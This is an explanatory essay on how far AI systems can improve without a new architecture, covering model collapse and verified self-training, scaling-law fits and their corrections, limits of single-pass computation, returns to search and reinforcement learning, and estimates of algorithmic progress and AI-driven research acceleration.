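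Accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse. For one common way of fitting models, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard assumptions even as real data shrink to a negligible share, but it also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the pictures still became less varied and lost details such as glasses. Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is partly because they define it differently. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight definitions in the research literature.

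Keeping old data prevents decline but doesn't explain how a model could improve. Filtering the model's output can improve it, because a verifier adds information each time it rejects an output. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an image generator first trained on only 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they deteriorated badly.

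The verifier's knowledge limits the improvement. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, the fitted average has drifted to 160 cm, and a verifier who believes the average is 172 cm rejects samples that look wrong. The fitted average will improve as it rises to 170 cm, then get slightly worse as it continues to 172 cm. Yi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple statistical model. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate moves, but it still ends up at 172 cm.

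A better version of the imitation argument is that a model trained on people's judgments can become more reliable than they are, but may learn their mistakes in the long run. Removing that limit requires feedback that doesn't repeat human opinion.

### Where new information comes from

Self-training can't create information in the technical sense, but computation can reveal consequences of known rules that may not appear in any text, such as the product of 7,919 and 6,841. These consequences are practically endless. AlphaGo Zero's games all followed from the rules of Go, and every theorem follows from its axioms.

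An exact checker makes this supply usable because it can distinguish a real consequence from a plausible error without being given the answer. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any mathematician believes the theorem. But it doesn't test whether the theorem is worth proving, so a system trained only on checked proofs could produce millions of correct but useless ones.

Other facts don't follow from any rules that people know. If the relevant biology is unknown, nobody can deduce from existing text whether a new drug damages the liver, so someone has to test it. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between models that choose among existing texts, models that generate new data internally and models that learn by acting on an environment. Only the last kind can discover unrecorded facts about the world.

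The speed of self-improvement depends heavily on the speed of feedback. If checking a proof takes a minute, one computer can check more than half a million in a year, and each result can guide the next attempt. If an experiment takes six months, 100 experiments in sequence take 50 years. A laboratory could run all 100 at once, but then none could build on the others' results. Better predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed, and accurate simulations might replace some. Even so, a self-improvement loop that works in mathematics could be thousands of times slower in medicine or farming, even with the same network.

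### Learning from experience

Work in slow fields also requires learning from a few attempts, as a new employee does in an unfamiliar job, rather than from millions of examples. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether leading models could learn this way. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The part used in the test takes a person two to four hours to play.

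Each model played the game 10 or 30 times. It had the rules and could keep notes. Only the last fifth of its games counted, so it could treat the earlier ones as practice. Scores stayed roughly flat over 30 games and remained far below those of an experienced human, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

The models seemed to explore too little. Before each game, players choose a deck of cards from 32 broad types. This choice can double the maximum score, but the models mostly kept to a few types. They also managed risk badly. A detailed strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

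That result is out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored much higher, with perfect scores on more than half of its attempts, by exploiting one powerful card. The best human tester had also found this trick. The researchers banned the card because it let players avoid most of the game's difficulties. The leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

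A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from practice, since a better model may start out stronger. The researchers therefore compared a model's best result after eight practice games with its result without practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

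The weights didn't change during these games, so anything a model learned had to be in its notes or in automatic summaries of earlier play. A fixed network can therefore improve with experience without further training, although five objectives is a modest gain from eight long games. Auditors hired by Epoch AI thought the test probably understates what models could learn with a better note-taking system.

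Astra does better still in shorter games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle environments, which players have to work out by trial and error. This suggests that slow learning from experience is not a permanent weakness of AI, although these games give feedback after every move, unlike most jobs.

### The mathematical results of 2026

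Mathematics provides the clearest cases of AI going beyond human text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Its work on open problems is better evidence, because somebody already knows the answers to a test.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three of the values. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so on large enough problems it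 takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, however small c is, though it may still be slow in practice.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

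Imitation can't explain this result. No human text contained the algorithm, and many published results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that the hypothesis was true. Most computer scientists would probably have given the wrong answer. The systems surely used a great deal of human mathematics, as a human discoverer would have, but they reached a conclusion that nobody had reached. Simpler proofs appeared quickly, which suggests that people could understand the idea once the systems had found it.

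The systems had different amounts of human help. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. By contrast, when Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory that December, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. That result shows what people and AI can do together, but is weaker evidence of what the AI could do alone.

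None of these results can be credited to a fixed architecture, because the companies keep their models' designs secret. An internal Claude model might be an older network with more training, a larger network of the same design or a new design. OpenAI attributes Astra to research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is compatible with all three possibilities. In Go, DeepMind could separate the effects of design and training because it trained old and new networks on the same games. A similar test here would be to take an earlier model that couldn't find the 3-SAT algorithm, train the same network further, and see whether it then could.

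## Diminishing returns to size, training and search

Outsiders can't run that test on a secret model, but experiments on open models show roughly how much a network of fixed size gains from more training and from working longer on each problem. Both gains usually shrink as training and working time increase, but they approach very different kinds of limits.

### More training for a network of fixed size

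In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 Transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their losses. To calculate the loss, take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln p over the text. The formula is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite network and finite data. DeepMind's published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

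The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model it gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Unlimited data would remove the last term and lower the loss to about 1.77. Lowering it further would require a larger network. The loss also approaches 1.77 slowly, because ten times as much text only about halves the data term. Fourteen trillion tokens would give a loss of 1.86, and 140 trillion would give 1.82.

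These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the published value of b was rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366), the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, which unlimited data would lower to about 1.90. The possible gain from more data is less than half what the original constants implied.

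The correction also removed an inconsistency. The original constants implied that a developer with a fixed budget should use about 70 tokens per weight, but DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, which is about what the corrected constants imply.

Developers now train many small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight. By the corrected formula, unlimited further text would lower that model's loss by only about 0.03, while its small size adds 0.17. These figures are a long extrapolation, since the runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, but they suggest that some small models already have most of what this kind of training can give them.

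But the formula describes one training recipe and one kind of text, and cleaner data or a better optimiser would change its constants. Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict human text, so it can make the model much better at mathematics after the prediction loss has levelled off.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall from 1.94 to 1.77 is substantial, because most of the 1.94 is the floor E, which no model can remove. Unlimited data would remove about two-thirds of the loss above that floor. The fall makes each token about 18% more probable on average, and this compounds over a text, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes more than ten million times as probable.

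Average loss can also change very little when a model improves on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and its correctness depends only on choosing the right method at one point. If training raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 90%, the model solves the problem nine times as often, but its average loss on the solution falls by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002.

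DeepMind used about as much computation to train Chinchilla as it had for an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many weights and was trained on about a quarter as much text. The original formula puts Gopher's loss only about 0.05 above Chinchilla's, but on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. An equal drop in loss could also come from better guesses about punctuation, so loss alone doesn't show which abilities have improved.

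### How much a network can store

The number of weights limits how much information a network can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured this with controlled sets of facts and found a limit of about two bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A network of 7 billion weights could hold about 14 billion bits of facts, which the study estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

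Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for networks that memorised random labels, so the measured limit depends a lot on the task and the training.

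At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 could store 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. A network with so little room can't predict well by memorising the text, so it has to find patterns. Morris and colleagues saw this in experiments on real text, where models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace those memories with more general knowledge.

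The number of facts a model stores is a poor measure of how well it reasons. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries of up to 20 bits each, or about 16 million bits. Long multiplication takes far less space to store and works for numbers of any length.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same contrast among real models. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on factual questions, many of them very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. But on general benchmarks, Li notes, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a model with only 3 billion weights that does very well on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers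 but is clearly behind large models on knowledge.

More computation can improve reasoning without adding storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested models that run their input through the same layers four times. They stored about two bits per weight, the same as ordinary models, but outperformed those with the same number of weights.

### What one pass cannot compute

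An ordinary Transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence per token, however long the input is.

Suppose five people sit in numbered chairs, and a list gives pairs of chairs whose occupants swap places. Working out who ends up where seems to require more sequential steps as the list grows. If so, no choice of weights lets a Transformer answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length, so further training can't remove this limit.

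The model can get round this by writing down the seating after each swap. Each pass then has to handle only one swap, because the model can read the latest arrangement from its own text. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much such steps add to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n.

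| Written steps | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the seating problem |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, but probably not whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | The seating problem, and any other that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

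The exclusions are only probable, because they rest on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that a Transformer can carry out any algorithm if it has unlimited written steps. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once.

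The limits on a single pass also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network might still handle any list of swaps that a person would give it. But in practice, models have struggled with quite short calculations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites two results from 2021. A model with 6 billion weights solved 5.2% of school mathematics problems when trained to answer without intermediate steps, and 20.6% when trained with them. The programming model Codex became two to three times less likely to succeed with each extra operation in a chain. Newer models can surely do more in one pass, but they also rely heavily on written reasoning.

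Distillation is limited because some long calculations won't fit into a single pass through the network, however good the training is. A self-improvement loop can still teach the model which steps to write. A fixed network's abilities therefore depend on how long it is allowed to work.

### Returns to search

More time helps only if the model uses it well, and the number of possible move sequences grows quickly with depth. If every position has 30 reasonable moves, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences for the next six moves. Looking one move further multiplies the work by 30, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the computation.

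Better guidance lets a search look further ahead with the same computation. If the network rules out all but three moves in each position, 729 million sequences are enough to look 18 moves ahead instead of six, provided the best move is always among the three.

Logarithmic returns also appear when a language model makes repeated attempts at a set of problems. If a model solves four problems once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts respectively, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve roughly one more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar 2024 result by Snell and colleagues, in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens the model used, until returns fell sharply at a point that depended on the task. If each doubling of tokens adds five percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% takes 16 times as many tokens, and raising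 it from 40% to 80% takes 256 times as many.

Recent models can keep improving their scores as they are given more tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested up to 12 leading models with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, models could use 5 million tokens per attempt, while published tests typically allow about 64,000. Scores on that exam, on research-level mathematics and on cybersecurity tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, while other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so AI progress has partly meant getting better at using extra tokens.

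In some of these runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right and could try again up to 999 times. Such feedback is rare in real work, and it mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and one set of software tasks. The mathematics results come from only 12 problems.

Without a good judge, extra attempts may achieve very little. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, combining three attempts by majority vote raised the average score by 0.5 points, and combining them by consensus lowered it by 0.2. Using the correct answer to choose the best attempt added 4.5 points. The model had often produced something better than its typical answer, but voting failed to select it. A higher reasoning setting didn't help either, but it used only 12% more tokens, and under a logarithmic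 law so small an increase would bring hardly any gain.

Long reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-weight models on 60 competition mathematics problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy rose until about 12,000 tokens and then fell. These models were fairly weak by 2026 standards, and the much larger budgets in the UK study show that the turning point varies between models.

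### Saturation in reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning also brings smaller gains over time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring this. They trained a network with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and fitted its success rate R on similar problems that they had kept out of training:

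R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation spent, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 61% and B is 1. It reaches 45.5% when C equals M, 58.2% with ten times as much computation and 60.7% with a hundred times as much. The first tenfold increase adds about 13 points and the second adds only 2.5.

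Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a training run and extended the curve to 100,000 hours. The measured results stayed close to the extended curve.

However, the ceiling depended on more than the network. One piece of software generated the model's answers and another updated its weights, and small numerical mismatches between the two disrupted training. Calculating the final layer more precisely in both raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% without changing the network's size or design. A developer who saw only the first run could have mistaken the effect of rounding errors for the limit of the network. Larger models had higher ceilings too. The training objective also affected the ceiling, whereas the order of the problems mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

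It is also hard to locate a ceiling before reaching it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that its runs were too short to estimate the ceiling, A, so it measured only how fast the models were improving. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to 200 steps of training, one with a ceiling and a logarithmic one without. The curves were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

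Cheng and colleagues also show that the same training can widen the range of problems a model can solve on one task and narrow it on another. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, pass@1024 fell even though the model did better on single attempts. On 240 questions from several benchmarks, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new. The researchers' mathematical model can explain both the gains and the losses as changes in how often a language model uses strategies it already has.

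### Computational hardness

One argument that intelligence has a limit applies to any design. Many useful problems, such as planning the shortest delivery route, are NP-hard, which means that with every known method that solves all cases, the work grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. If the work doubles with every extra stop on the route, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more stops in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Greater intelligence might therefore bring surprisingly little benefit.

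The argument gives some reason to doubt that computing power alone will put AI far ahead of humans at every task. But it can't show that the limit is at the human level, because human brains face the same problems and also have limited computation. For example, even an experienced dispatcher can't find the perfect route through hundreds of stops.

Hardness results of this kind also usually concern the worst cases, and real problems are often much easier. Delivery addresses cluster along streets, for example, which rules out most possible routes. A company rarely needs the perfect route, and one that is 2% longer may be almost as good. A system could be far better than people at finding good routes without solving the hardest cases exactly. Microsoft's *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on kinds of task that could all benefit from step-by-step work, including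 two sets of NP-hard problems.

Assumptions about hardness can also be wrong, as OpenAI's computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed in October 2026. Even if every remaining conjecture is true, such theorems still need to be connected to the behaviour of real trained models, which Kolaitis and Sengupta regard as a central challenge.

### Where a maximum would lie

Slower gains don't imply a maximum. A quantity that rises with the logarithm of computation gains the same amount from every tenfold increase, without limit. In practice, cost limits the gains. After six tenfold increases, a one-dollar calculation costs a million dollars, and few customers would pay that for a slightly better answer. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would make further gains affordable without any change to the network.

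Even a real maximum could lie above human ability. AlphaGo Zero was already far better than the best human players by the time its rating had almost levelled off. Most limits measured in language models have no such human reference point. We can't tell from a loss of 1.77, a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight or a success rate of 61% how the network compares with a person. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same problems, because a harder set would lower both the model's ceiling and people's scores.

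The answer probably also varies by task. A fixed network could level off far above any chemist at recalling the properties of compounds, but below a good chemist at running a laboratory.

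## How much progress comes without a new architecture

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, are both Transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed to reach a given ability about tenfold a year, or a millionfold over six years. The differences between the two models' designs seem too small to explain a gain that large. If most of the gain came from other sources, AI has already improved greatly within one basic design, and AI systems might be able to continue that progress.

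The guess is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2 to 50 times a year, which compounds to between 64 and about 16 billion times over six years.

### Progress measured in computation

A new model can be better than an old one because its developers used more computation, better data, better training methods or a new architecture. Researchers compare these by expressing each as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old recipe needs 100 days on a set of chips and a new recipe gets the same result in 50 days on the same chips, the gain is 2. Our World in Data estimates that since 2010, developers of notable models have multiplied their training computation by about 4.3 each year.

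Gains multiply, so they are easiest to count in doublings. A 16-fold gain and a twofold gain together make a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, four of them from the larger gain.

Some changes help large models more than small ones, so a single number for the efficiency gain can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function, f(C), of the computation C that the old recipe uses. The new recipe matches the old one's performance with C/f(C). When f(C) rises with C, the same invention saves a larger share of computation as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything else.

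### What the Transformer was worth

Estimates of the Transformer's contribution vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a 7.2-fold gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the algorithmic gains over nine years. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

Josephson's team also tested three smaller changes together on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, rotary embeddings give it each token's position in the text, and FlashAttention speeds up one of the Transformer's main calculations. The combined gain was about 3.5 times. FlashAttention isn't a design change, though, since it gives the same answers as the slower calculation. The comparison with the Transformer's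 gain of 10 to 50 times is also uneven, because that figure comes from published work on large models and the 3.5 from an experiment on a small one.

Gundlach and colleagues compared designs more directly by training small Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. As they grew, early and modern Transformers, by contrast, improved at almost the same rate. The researchers then extrapolated these results to training runs of the size used in 2023.

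| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| More training text per weight | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

The second row is the Chinchilla finding about how much training text to use for a network of a given size. Applying it doesn't change the architecture.

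A single switch of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain in the table, but part of that gain came later, without another new architecture. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about 77 times. Most of the rise to 352 times came from developers training larger models, so a design from 2017 was still producing new gains six years later.

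The largest networks in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of untested computation. The figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low. The broad pattern of one large design change followed by many small ones is more believable.

### Progress among Transformers

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied the period after the switch to Transformers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical published model recipe and public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. DeepMind had separated the effects of design and training in Go in much the same way.

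With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Since the two gains were largely independent, they multiply to about 44-fold, and data supplied nearly two-thirds of the doublings in that combined gain. Architecture supplied less than the remaining third, because the recipes also include better optimisers and training schedules.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Many design changes made large training runs possible by keeping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control or the chips from running out of memory. An experiment on small models can't measure that benefit. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from clean data, because they have little capacity to waste on bad data. The split between gains from data and gains from design could be quite different for the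 leading models.

How much progress comes without a new architecture also depends on what counts as new. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the weights are therefore unused for any given token, which saves computation. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips, though mixture of experts was only one of several savings. A more recent case is the looped Transformer, which passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra works this way.

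If an architecture is the kinds of parts a network has and how they connect, both of these are new architectures. By that definition, moving a Transformer's normalisation step from one side of a layer to the other also creates a new architecture, and hardly any two generations of leading models share one. Engineers still call them all Transformers. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether almost all or almost none of the progress since 2019 came within one architecture.

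A more useful test might be whether a change alters how quickly performance improves with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed that rate, but the later adjustments they tried didn't. Mixture of experts is a borderline case because they didn't test it and took a figure of two times from other research.

### The record since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated recent progress from the test scores of 179 models. They combined the scores into a single capability number and assumed that

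capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, estimated from families of models trained with one recipe, and b is the quality of everything else. b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, and k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range for this factor was 1 to 50, mostly because different model families gave different values of k.

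Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so by these figures slightly more than half of the progress would have happened with no increase in training computation. But b combines architecture, data and training methods.

Some of the rise in b certainly needed no new architecture, because it came from reinforcement learning, which changes only a model's weights. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

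In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly each predicted unseen text before any reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, was hardly better at prediction, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have changed its architecture in those years to make models cheaper, but the changes can't have improved prediction much.

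*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the probability a model assigns to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year on average, compared with about 2% before.

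A new architecture is one of several things that could have caused this. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, which would produce a sharp bend in the record without any sudden discovery. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the bend is a measurement artefact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

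*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶. If both figures are right, Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that took less than 11% of Astra's computation. Kaplan also says that outsiders usually overestimate the computation used to train Claude, so the estimate for Astra may be too high as well.

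None of these records isolates architecture, because a better design, cleaner data and a larger network all reduce loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* comes closest, by estimating how fast open reasoning models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the recent progress in open models seems to have come from later training and longer reasoning, which don't require a new design. The other half could have come from anything that improves pretraining, including more computation.

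### The condition for self-sustaining gains

People have directed nearly all of this research so far. If AI systems took it over, each improvement in software would also improve the researchers, and progress might feed itself. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, explains a common model of this with one parameter:

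r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research, and that the first doubling of accumulated research takes eight months. If r is 2, that doubling makes software four times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the work goes four times as fast, so it takes four months, and the one after that takes two. If r is 0.5, the first doubling makes software only 1.41 times as efficient, so the next two take about 11 and 16 months. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

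In the model, efficiency gains count the same whether they come from better data filters or new kinds of layer, so the feedback could in principle run for a long time on one architecture.

It does assume that computing power stays roughly fixed, but past progress happened while it was growing fast. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in small training runs but by a factor of 4 in runs 100,000 times as large. Anyone who measures its value after years of growth in computing power will credit it with gains that came partly from the extra chips. During a software explosion there would be few extra chips, so the true r would be lower than the measured one.

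Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company triples its training computation in a year and measures an efficiency gain of 3.3 times (1.7 doublings), when the gain at the old scale would have been 2.5 times (1.3 doublings). Even that difference would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

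Fixed computing power probably restricts some kinds of research more than others. Josephson argues that the largest past gains, above all the Transformer, needed a lot of computation to discover and confirm. Improvements to data look easier. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could find many of them by training models on different data and seeing which do best. If so, AI researchers short of chips would make progress most easily without changing the architecture.

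Many people in the industry expect the feedback to produce a sudden takeoff. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a sceptic's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). By late 2026 there was some direct evidence to debate.

### AI doing the research

METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of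 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The 80% is the most disputed figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computation makes it twice as fast. With computation fixed, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. When Tadepalli counts those chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

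Another explanation gives AI researchers almost no role. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Neither this explanation nor METR's requires a new architecture.

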